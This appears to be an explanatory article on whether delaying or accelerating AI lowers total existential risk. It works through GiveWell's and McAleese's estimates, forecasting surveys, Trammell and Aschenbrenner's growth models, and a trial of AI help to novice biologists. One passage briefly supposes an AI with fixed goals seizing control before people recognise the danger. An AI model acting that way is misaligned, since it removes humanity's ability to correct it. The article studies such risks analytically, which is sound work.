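The hazard may also fall during a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that are already ahead of safety remain dangerous when development stops, but the danger shrinks as safety research catches up. By Gan's figures, a year of safety research cuts the hazard from a given level of AI to about 36% of what it was. A falling hazard would justify a longer pause than a constant one. But both models cover disasters that AI systems cause themselves, and research on controlling such systems might do little to stop people from using them to design a pathogen or plan an attack.

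## Two estimates of how AI timing changes total risk

Under the timing rule, delaying AI lowers total risk only while AI risk falls by more than d(1 − p) a year, where d is the yearly hazard that AI would remove. Two authors have estimated this tradeoff and reached different conclusions. Nick Beckstead's *Differential technological development* (2015), a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, found that bringing advanced AI forward could easily lower the risk of human extinction. In 2022, Stephen McAleese found that a year's delay would lower total risk if the only other dangers were natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage. He was less sure once he included the dangers from other new technologies.

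### GiveWell's calculation

Beckstead took his estimates from a conference on global catastrophic risk held in Oxford in July 2008, where the organisers asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, give these median estimates of extinction risk:

| Cause | Risk of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% |
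| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| All wars | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |
| Any cause | 19% |

Participants guessed the overall figure separately, so the other rows don't add up to it. The row for all wars includes nuclear war. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to take the results too seriously. For example, they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Beckstead suspected that the participants were unusually worried about such disasters.

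Subtracting AI's 5% leaves 14 percentage points of risk from other causes. Beckstead spread these evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that the other risks would become negligible once someone had developed advanced AI safely. Each year sooner that AI arrives then removes 14/85 of a point, or about 0.16 points, of this risk.

An earlier arrival also leaves less time to prepare, which raises the risk from AI. This cancels the fall in other risks if AI risk rises by the same 0.16 points, or 3.3% of its starting value. If AI arrives ten years sooner, other risks fall by 1.65 points, and AI risk would have to rise by a third to cancel the benefit.

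Beckstead could not think of a simple and reasonable way to model how much AI risk would rise, so he gave an example in which 20 more years of safety research would halve AI risk from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of research then lowers AI risk by an average of 0.125 percentage points, less than the 0.16 points of other risk that each year of waiting adds. On these numbers, faster AI makes extinction less likely. Beckstead saw that this conflicted with the view that speeding up AI research is dangerous, but he concluded only that the net effect was unclear, because other reasonable numbers reverse the result.

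Fairly small changes in the assumptions can change the answer. If research could halve AI risk in less than about 15 years, it would lower that risk by an average of more than 0.16 points a year, and delay would be safer. The timing of the reduction also matters. If AI risk still took 20 years to halve but fell by a constant fraction each year, it would fall by 0.17 points in the first year, which would almost exactly offset the other risks for that year.

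The ratio of AI risk to all other risks combined matters even more. It was a little over a third in the survey, and in the 20-year example the answer reverses once it reaches about half. Brian Tomasik commented under the post that he thought AI risk was nearly ten times as large as the rest. At that ratio, a 0.12% rise in AI risk would cancel the benefit of a year's acceleration, so he took the model as a reason not to speed up AI.

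The assumption that other risks arrive evenly over time is also doubtful. Nanotechnology accounts for 5.5 of the 14 points, and the kind people feared did not exist. If it were due in 2060 and AI in 2050, bringing AI forward to 2049 would not change the risk from nanotechnology. If AI were due in 2061, bringing it forward to 2059 could remove that risk entirely.

According to GiveWell's post, attempts to speed up AI would also have the most effect in the futures where speed does the least good. A given research paper probably brings AI forward by more if AI is 20 years away than if it is a century away. But if AI is close, people are less likely to be ready for it, and there will be fewer other dangerous technologies for it to guard against.

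### McAleese's calculation

McAleese first estimated the risk if somebody built a superintelligence immediately, which he put at 50%. He chose a figure above Toby Ord's estimate of 10% because Ord had assumed that people would first make a serious effort to reduce the danger. McAleese thought the risk could be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment research, but he chose a lower figure because researchers had done some by 2022.

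McAleese then estimated that each year of alignment research would lower this risk by about 1 percentage point. This is the same as assuming that researchers need 50 years to solve the problem, since 50 points divided by 50 years is 1 point a year. He describes the two figures as a bottom-up and a top-down estimate, but each is the other rearranged, and neither is based on measurement. He calls them very uncertain.

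The steady pace is a guess too. Progress might slow once researchers had solved the easier problems, or speed up as more people joined the field and the AI systems they studied came to resemble the first superintelligence. McAleese assumed that these effects would roughly cancel. If each year instead removed 2% of the remaining risk, AI risk would still fall by about 1 point in the first year, but after 50 years it would be 18% rather than zero.

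McAleese compared this 1-point benefit with the extra exposure to other dangers, using Ord's estimates. Natural disasters and natural pandemics each carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a century, so each adds 0.0001 percentage points per year of delay. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each carry about 1 in 1,000, or 0.001 points a year. Together these state risks add about 0.003 points a year, roughly a three-hundredth of the benefit of delay.

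McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much state risk. That delay would add about 3 points, but he estimated that alignment research would be finished after the first 50 years, so there would be no reason to wait nearly so long.

McAleese thought the risks from other new technologies were the best argument for hurrying AI development. Ord put the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 for other dangers of human origin. McAleese treated these as transition risks and combined them into about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Bostrom's argument from order of arrival applies to them, but McAleese pointed out that hurrying would also leave less time for alignment research, which could cancel or outweigh the benefit.

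McAleese concluded that speeding up AI might lower total risk if the risk from other technologies is higher than AI risk or rising, but that delaying AI would lower total risk if the risk from other technologies is fairly low or falling. He thought another year of delay might well help even if nobody could slow the other technologies, because AI was probably more dangerous than any of them. He did not think this justified a delay of centuries, because each extra year would eventually add more risk from other technologies than alignment research removed.

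He preferred differential technological development, which would slow the other dangerous technologies as well as AI. He warned that a delay could backfire if cheap computing power built up and let many more groups build a superintelligence. He also warned that a war could make AI development more reckless. Given these uncertainties, he recommended work that would help whether AI came early or late, such as alignment research, reducing other existential risks and keeping the peace.

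### Why the answers differ

The table applies the timing rule to both sets of numbers. The hazard in the first column is slightly above 0.16 because it is a 14% probability converted into a yearly rate. In the last column, the risk from other technologies is spread evenly over the century.

| | GiveWell's example | McAleese, state risks only | McAleese, with other technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
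| AI risk p at the start | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Yearly fall in AI risk | 0.125 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Hazard d that AI removes | 0.18% a year | 0.003% a year | 0.09% a year |
| Break-even rate d(1 − p) | 0.17 points | 0.002 points | 0.05 points |
| Effect of delay on total risk | Raises it | Lowers it | Lowers it |

McAleese's figures support delay more strongly than his conclusion does. The effect of a delay depends on how much each risk changes in a year, but he compares the risks over a century, 8% from other technologies and 10% from AI, and finds them about equal. On his numbers, delay lowers AI risk by more than 20 times as much as it raises the risk from other technologies, so it would raise total risk only if his 1-point figure were at least 20 times too high.

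Delaying superintelligence could still raise total risk if another dangerous technology is about to arrive. Suppose that a year's delay would let engineered pandemics become possible before superintelligence, and that superintelligence would otherwise have prevented their whole 1-in-30 risk. The delay would then add about 1.7 points of risk and remove only 1.

The largest difference between the two calculations is the yearly fall in AI risk, which in percentage points is eight times larger in McAleese's than in GiveWell's. The main cause of the disagreement is the starting value of p, which is 50% in McAleese's calculation and 5% in GiveWell's. A year of research removes 2% of the starting AI risk in McAleese's calculation and 2.5% in GiveWell's example, so the larger fall does not come from more optimism about safety research.

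Swapping that one input between the two estimates confirms this. With McAleese's assumption that AI risk starts at 50% and research halves it in 20 years, the risk falls by 1.25 points a year, and GiveWell's estimate switches to favoring delay by a wide margin. With GiveWell's assumption that it starts at 5% and research eliminates it in 50 years, the benefit of delay in McAleese's estimate shrinks to 0.1 points a year, barely above the break-even rate of 0.09. The other hazards matter less, although GiveWell's result was so close that using McAleese's lower figure for them would also have reversed it.

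The 5% and the 50% also measure different things. The conference participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, allowing for the chance that nobody would build superintelligence by then and for the preparation they expected. McAleese estimated the risk if somebody built superintelligence immediately. The timing rule compares building AI now with building it slightly later, so it requires a figure like McAleese's. GiveWell's post acknowledges that the survey figure must include assumptions about when AI will arrive and how ready people will be, but the model does not correct for them.

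### Forecasts from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides a better baseline than the 2008 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They spent four months forecasting, arguing in teams and revising their numbers. The tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction.

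According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For AI alone, Rose Hadshar reports medians of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The gap was widest for engineered pathogens, where Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives 1% for biorisk experts and 0.01% for superforecasters. The biorisk expert figure comes from only seven people, and the organisers recruited some of the experts because they already studied existential risk.

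Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their record does not show which group to believe. Those questions covered events only a few years ahead, and nobody knows how well accuracy on them predicts accuracy on forecasts for 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, despite months of discussion and rewards for persuasive arguments.

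Estimates from outside the tournament vary even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, experts chosen for their concern about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The EA Forum post *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* gives 50% for AI, 1% for engineered pandemics and 0.3% for nuclear war, though its author endorses these numbers only weakly.

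### How fast safety must improve

None of these forecasters estimated how fast AI risk would fall during a delay. The timing rule can instead show how fast it would need to fall. If a year of safety research removes a share k of present AI risk, delay lowers total risk when:

k > d(1 − p)/p

The table below assumes that the non-AI risks are spread evenly over the years each forecast covers and that AI would end those risks. The last two columns give the smallest k that makes delay worthwhile, the first counting only engineered pathogens and nuclear war and the second counting every cause except AI.

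| Forecast | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | All non-AI causes | k needed, pathogens and nuclear war | k needed, all non-AI causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference | 5% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.62% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
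| EA Forum post | 50% | 1% | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.02% | 0.07% |

McAleese's guess for k was 2%, and GiveWell's example used 2.5%. If AI would end only the dangers from pathogens and nuclear war, either value is high enough to justify delay in every row, including the 2008 survey's. GiveWell's result therefore depended on AI also preventing other wars, nanotechnology disasters and dangers that the survey did not list.

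When all non-AI causes are counted, the 2008 figures still favour faster AI, and the superforecasters' figures fall between the two guesses for k. The superforecasters worry little about AI, but their figures are still close to break-even because they also worry little about the other causes they could name. Pathogens and nuclear war make up less than a seventh of their non-AI risk. Most of the rest has no stated cause, and it is hard to be confident that AI would prevent a danger nobody has identified.

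The tournament's AI figures probably understate p, for the same reason as the 2008 survey. A questionnaire after the tournament asked for the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The wording did not specify AI as the cause of extinction, so these figures may include other dangers. If we use them for p and count all other causes, the k needed falls to 0.8% for superforecasters and 0.6% for experts, well below both guesses.

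The answer changes more easily when somebody combines one group's view of AI with another group's view of other dangers. The next table gives the k needed for each combination:

| AI risk p | Pathogens and nuclear war, superforecasters | Pathogens and nuclear war, experts | All non-AI causes, 2008 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.9% | 17% | Over 100% |
| 0.38% | 0.3% | 5.2% | 47% |
| 3% | 0.03% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
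| 20% | 0.004% | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

If k is 2%, delay raises total risk in five of the fifteen cases, all of which combine a low AI risk with a higher estimate of other dangers. It does so when AI risk is below about 0.05% in the first column, 1% in the second and 8% in the third. Delay can therefore raise or lower total risk within the range of published forecasts, but if AI risk is 10% or more, at least a short delay lowers total risk in every column.

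That conclusion still depends on some progress in safety research, which we can't infer from any forecast of extinction by cause. If AI ended only half of the other dangers, each required value of k would be half as large.

The estimates differ even more in the size of the effect than in its sign. With k at 2% and the experts' figures for pathogens and nuclear war, a year's delay lowers total risk by 0.04 percentage points if AI risk is 3%, but by about 1 point if it is 50%. In GiveWell's example, a year's delay raises total risk by about 0.04 points. Someone who accepts the low estimates of AI risk should therefore expect a year's delay or speedup to make little difference to total risk.

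### A 2026 survey of fast and slow progress

The newest of these forecasts come from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. The survey covered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. Humanity would survive most of these, so the figures cannot directly replace the extinction estimates. Unlike the tournament, however, the survey had separate questions for worlds with fast and slow AI progress.

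*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, considers a fast scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant by then. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with fast progress and 2% with slow progress. With fast progress, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

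The published summary gives no total for the slow scenario, but it reports that experts attributed roughly 30% of the risk there to AI. They put AI's risk at 2%, which implies a total of about 7%. The experts seem to expect about twice as much catastrophic risk in the fast scenario. In their written reasons, forecasters agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

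The comparison favours slower progress, though it probably exaggerates the benefit. Some of the AI risk in the slow world may only have moved to after 2100, which the survey doesn't cover. The 7% total is also rough, because it comes from dividing one median by another.

The experts' figures also cast doubt on GiveWell and McAleese's shared assumption that advanced AI would reduce other risks. Subtracting AI risk from the total leaves about 5 points of other risk in both worlds. If the experts expected advanced AI to protect people from pandemics and wars, their figure for other risk should be clearly lower in the fast world, where that protection would arrive sooner. Some of them considered AI so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, so the division between the two kinds of risk is uncertain. But if fast progress doesn't reduce the other dangers,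 d is close to zero, and almost any improvement in AI safety would make a delay worthwhile.

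## Trammell and Aschenbrenner: when faster technology lowers the chance of catastrophe

In the estimates so far, only AI's arrival date changes, and everything else happens when it otherwise would. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, ask what happens to total risk if all technology arrives sooner. They find that total risk often falls, even when many of the new technologies are dangerous.

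The argument dates from 2019, when Aschenbrenner asked for comments on a first draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He later summarized its message on his website, in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The draft was less sweeping, because in it he also allowed that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if larger economies were much more dangerous and returns to research fell quickly.

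In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up all technology typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. The December 2025 version, their current position, focuses on the growth rate that minimises risk, which they say is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster growth brings more consumption and less risk up to that rate, but beyond it technology is moving too fast for safety, a possibility that was much less prominent in the 2024 version. The derivations below come from the 2024 version.

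### Adding up risk by level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up cumulative risk X by level of technology instead of by year. Suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, so that every danger is a state risk. If A rises at speed g, a small advance dA takes dA/g years, and:

X = ∫ λ(A_t) dt = ∫ [λ(A)/g(A)] dA

(If each doubling of technology counts as an equal step, g is the ordinary growth rate.) As long as technology keeps advancing, it passes through every level once, whatever its speed. Passing through a level twice as fast halves the time spent there, which halves the risk there.

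Suppose, for illustration, that four stages of technology lie ahead, followed by perfect safety:

| Stage | Hazard rate per year | Cumulative risk at 20 years per stage | Cumulative risk at 10 years per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| All later stages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.16 | 0.08 |

In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 14.8% at the normal speed and 7.7% at double speed. Doubling the speed for one year removes one year of exposure to the current hazard rate, so it lowers X more when that rate is higher, by 0.001 in stage 1 and by 0.004 in stage 3.

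The benefit depends on every later stage also arriving sooner. If stage 3 began a year early but stage 4 still began on its original date, the world would spend an extra year at 0.4% instead of 0.2%, and X would rise by 0.002. A company raises risk in this way when it releases one dangerous system early without bringing forward whatever would make that system safe.

### Why stopping is not safe

If progress stopped permanently in stage 2, the hazard would stay at 0.2% a year. The chance of catastrophe would pass 50% after about 350 years and reach 98% after 2,000. If progress stops at any hazard above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, even if continued progress would have made humanity safe.

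Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of biotechnology again. If the world kept repeating the past century, a catastrophe would presumably happen eventually.

Faster progress can't guarantee survival either. If advanced technology never becomes almost perfectly safe, X is infinite at the normal speed, and a temporary acceleration only changes when the catastrophe comes. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make X finite. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves with every doubling of technology. If technology improves each year by 2% of today's level, the hazard falls so slowly that catastrophe is certain. If technology instead grows by 2% a year, compounding, X is 0.5 and humanity has a 61% chance of surviving for good.

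The stagnation argument also assumes that the hazard stays fixed if technology stops advancing. But people could go on negotiating arms treaties or stockpiling vaccines without inventing anything, which might keep lowering the hazard. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an online essay, accepts that halting technology would not keep the world as it is, but points out that this leaves open whether people should speed up, favour protective technologies or stop AI altogether, because each has its own risks.

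### A ten-year leap and the infinite horizon

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate a world in which society spends more on safety as it becomes richer. The simulation starts in 1949, when war between nuclear superpowers became possible, and today is year 75. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1%, to match the Stern Review, and have it rise by 2% a year for roughly another 25 years before it begins to fall. In this simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving permanently from today onward.

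They then let technology jump forward by ten years today. This removes the next ten years from the hazard curve, and with them a cumulative risk of:

0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt from 0 to 10 = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) = 0.011

The chance of survival rises by a factor of e^0.011, from 65% to about 65.7%. This gain of 0.7 percentage points is small compared with the 35% risk that remains, most of which comes after the hazard peaks. The 65% is only an illustration, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make the rise and fall of the hazard easy to see on a graph.

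The gain also takes a long time to appear. For any given date, the leap removes the risk of the next ten years and adds the risk of the ten years that would have followed that date. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by that date only if the added years are safer than the removed ones. In the simulation, this holds only for dates about a century or more ahead. Over the next 25 years, the leap raises the chance of catastrophe from 3.2% to 3.7%. A reader of the 2019 draft raised a similar objection, that faster growth seemed to increase the risk of extinction over the next hundred years.

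The example with four stages shows the same reversal:

| Year | Chance of catastrophe by then, normal speed | Chance of catastrophe by then, double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 40 | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 45 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 60 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| 80 | 14.8% | 7.7% |

Someone who cares only about the next 40 years should prefer the normal speed. So should someone who values every future year of survival but discounts at a rate much above 4%, if growth brings no other benefit. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in this model concern for the short term can justify slowing down, whereas people usually associate caution about technology with concern for the distant future.

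The time horizon matters even more if the danger ahead is large compared with the danger today. Suppose the present hazard is only 0.01% a year and reaching safety means passing through a cumulative risk of 1, or a 63% chance of catastrophe. Going on gives a 37% chance of permanent survival and stopping forever gives none, but the cumulative risk from stopping would take 10,000 years to reach the same level. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, includes the objection that the argument may break down if the peak in risk is high enough, with AI as the example. The accounting still holds at a high peak, since time spent there is especially dangerous. But a higher peak means that someone needs a longer horizon to prefer crossing it to stopping, and it makes lowering the peak instead more valuable.

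### When the danger comes from development itself

A state-risk model favours speed almost by construction. For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). With B(A) for the danger of developing technology at level A:

λ = B(A) · g^ζ

X = ∫ B(A) · g^(ζ−1) dA

If society does not change its safety policy, doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ and halves the time it lasts:

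| ζ | Hazard rate is multiplied by | Cumulative risk is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

Acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect on it if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. At ζ = 1, each new technology carries the same risk regardless of how many others are being developed at the same time, as in Charles Jones's models. A value above 1 means developments are more dangerous together than one after another, perhaps because inspectors can't keep up or people don't have time to learn from early accidents.

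If all the danger comes from development, stopping completely is the safest policy for any value of ζ, because it prevents the later experiments that slowing down would only postpone. When ζ is below 1, slowing down without stopping is more dangerous than continuing at the normal speed.

### The safest speed

The real world has both kinds of risk. A simple example, which is not from the paper, combines them by making the hazard rate:

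λ = a + b · g^ζ

Here a is the state risk, and b · g^ζ is the transition risk. Advancing technology by a fixed amount takes time in proportion to 1/g, so the cumulative risk along the way is proportional to:

a/g + b · g^(ζ−1)

Faster growth lowers the first term and, if ζ is above 1, raises the second. Their sum is smallest when:

g^ζ = a / [b(ζ − 1)]

With a = 0.001, b = 2.5 and ζ = 2, the safest growth rate is 2% a year:

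| Growth rate g | Years for technology to double | Hazard rate per year | Chance of catastrophe per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 0.11% | 13.7% |
| 1% | 69 | 0.13% | 8.3% |
| 2% | 35 | 0.20% | 6.7% |
| 4% | 17 | 0.50% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 10.1% | 29.5% |

The slowest speed has the lowest hazard rate, but it is not the safest because it leaves the world exposed for 139 years. Halving or doubling the safest speed adds less than two percentage points to the risk, but growth of 20% a year, ten times the safest rate, more than quadruples the risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse have roughly that pace in mind when they write of a century of progress in a decade.

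The safest rate depends on how the two risks compare today. In the next table, growth is currently 2% a year:

| Transition risk compared with state risk at 2% growth | ζ = 1.5 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 14.7% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Equal | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Ten times as large | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The December 2025 text reaches the same general result, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the growth rate that minimises risk may be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". This settles little in practice, as the table shows, because a positive rate can be far below the present one. People who agree that complete stagnation is dangerous may still disagree about whether technology is now moving too fast.

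### How wealth changes spending on safety

Society's spending on safety can also change with its wealth. In the 2024 model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard. While people are poor, they accept the dangers of new technology because they badly need the extra consumption. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival is worth more, so they give up a larger share. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. If risk aversion η is above 1, the hazard falls quickly enough to give humanity a chance of surviving for good. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a further benefit of faster growth, that society is rich enough sooner "to pivot hard to safety". The prospect of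 a richer future also makes today's society more careful, because it has more to lose. For transition risk, a brief acceleration after this spending has begun lowers cumulative risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(η − 1), where β measures how sharply the hazard falls as society gives up consumption. This limit is always higher than the limit of 1 that applies without a policy response. It may be too generous, because the model assumes that one sacrifice protects against several experiments at once, which is true of monitoring wastewater for pathogens but not of safety equipment that every laboratory must buy.

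### Speeding up one technology alone

These results apply when the whole sequence of technologies moves faster, including the protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety policies and tools keep to their own schedule. Scaled so that the hazard starts at 1% a year, it becomes:

λ_t = 0.01 × (1 + t/10)^k × (1 + t/10)^(−2)

The factor with k is dangerous technology, which becomes more hazardous as it advances. The other factor is protection, which improves with time whatever happens to technology. If k is below 1, the cumulative risk over all future time is 0.1/(1 − k):

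| k | Cumulative risk X | Chance of surviving for good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0% |

Accelerating the dangerous technology from k = 0.5 to k = 1.5 lowers the chance of survival from 82% to 0%, although the hazard rate falls towards zero in both cases. Survival is most likely at k = 0, where the technology stops advancing. This reverses the stagnation result because protection keeps improving even then.

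A less extreme example shows roughly how effective the separate protection would have to be. In the four-stage world, suppose an international inspection system will begin in year 40, whatever the speed of technology. At double speed, humanity has already passed all four stages by then, so the system comes too late and X is still 0.08. At the normal speed, X is 0.06 by year 40, and another 0.10 lies ahead. The normal speed is safer if the system removes more than 80% of that remaining hazard.

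AI is hard to place between these cases. If it speeds up research in every field, developing it faster might bring forward vaccines and other defences along with the weapons. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that human institutions may not keep up. Research on controlling AI may also fall behind research on making it more capable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result supports faster AI development only to the extent that such development also brings forward whatever would keep AI and other technologies safe.

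*AI acceleration*, a commentary on the paper in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, omits this condition. It concludes that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all", because if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to AI risk. This is correct if the danger comes from time spent between steps. If each step carries a fixed risk, the total risk is the same at either speed, and if haste makes the steps more dangerous, the shorter schedule may be worse.

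### How sensitive AI risk must be to speed

For AI, ζ is probably above 1 if extra time allows useful safety research. How far above 1 it must be for slower development to lower total risk can be worked out from the transition risk p and the hazard d that AI would remove. Suppose that the remaining development takes T years at the present speed. Taking 1% longer adds 1% of dT to the background risk, and it removes about (ζ − 1)% of the cumulative transition risk, which is −ln(1 − p). Slowing down slightly therefore lowers total risk when:

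ζ > 1 + dT / [−ln(1 − p)]

With ten years of development remaining, the condition gives:

| AI risk p at the present speed | Smallest ζ if d = 0.1% a year | Smallest ζ if d = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 11 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.01 | 1.1 |

If p is 10% and the other dangers are no larger than the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, the risk from AI has to rise only slightly more than in proportion to speed for slower development to be safer. If p is 1%, that risk must rise with the square of speed. The disagreement between GiveWell and McAleese depends on much the same numbers.

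These figures count all the danger from AI as transition risk, but AI systems may also be dangerous for as long as they are in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's accounting to a lab whose systems carry both risks. As in Gan's model of racing labs, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this model, the transition risk depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, so ζ = 1.

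If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down in this model mainly prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. A rule that cut capability research from 50% to 7.7% of the lab's computing power would stretch development to 30 months and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. If safety research is productive, a similar limit that also reserved computing power for it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 points across ten versions of the model. The reduction comes from what researchers learn in the extra time, as in Binder's model. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

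In the same model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab then moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the lab is then waiting with a more dangerous system. The early pause helps because ζ is 1. If the transition risk rose more than proportionally with speed, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

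### Objections and replies

According to a *Summary* of his paper, David Thorstad objected that the model in the 2020 version made consumption the source of danger, although technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. In the 2024 version, the hazard depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. It does answer that narrow point, but the fall in the hazard still depends on governments responding to danger roughly as the model's planner does.

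Governments may not respond that way if they fear one another. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that countries build dangerous technology for fear of conquest, however rich they are. Wealth would then pay for more weapons as well as more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy can weaken or reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that current policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting, because otherwise faster growth still makes society take safety seriously sooner. Rivalry between AI developers could easily be such a failure, at least until one of them had built a superintelligence.

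The response may also come too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* raises the possibility that an AI with fixed goals takes control before people recognise the danger, after which no amount of wealth would make them safe. The response is slow even in the simulation, where the hazard falls by only about half a per cent a year after its peak and takes well over a century to halve. If the AI transition lasts a few years, growing wealth will do very little to make it safer, although a government could still increase safety spending at once.

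Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not treat their result as a case against regulation. In their model, growth helps partly because it hastens strict regulation, and they distance themselves from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's opposition to heavy AI rules. They favour well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow technology in general. A limit on the most dangerous AI experiments could qualify, even if it delayed superintelligence, as long as work on vaccines and other defences continued at full speed.

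## Pandemics: how AI raises and lowers the risk

The earlier calculations assumed that AI would halve, end or double the pandemic hazard, but there is little evidence for any such figure. Researchers have measured AI's help to would-be attackers in some detail, but much of the evidence on defence still consists of plans.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, help beginners with the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. About half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic,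 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no laboratory instructions.

The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

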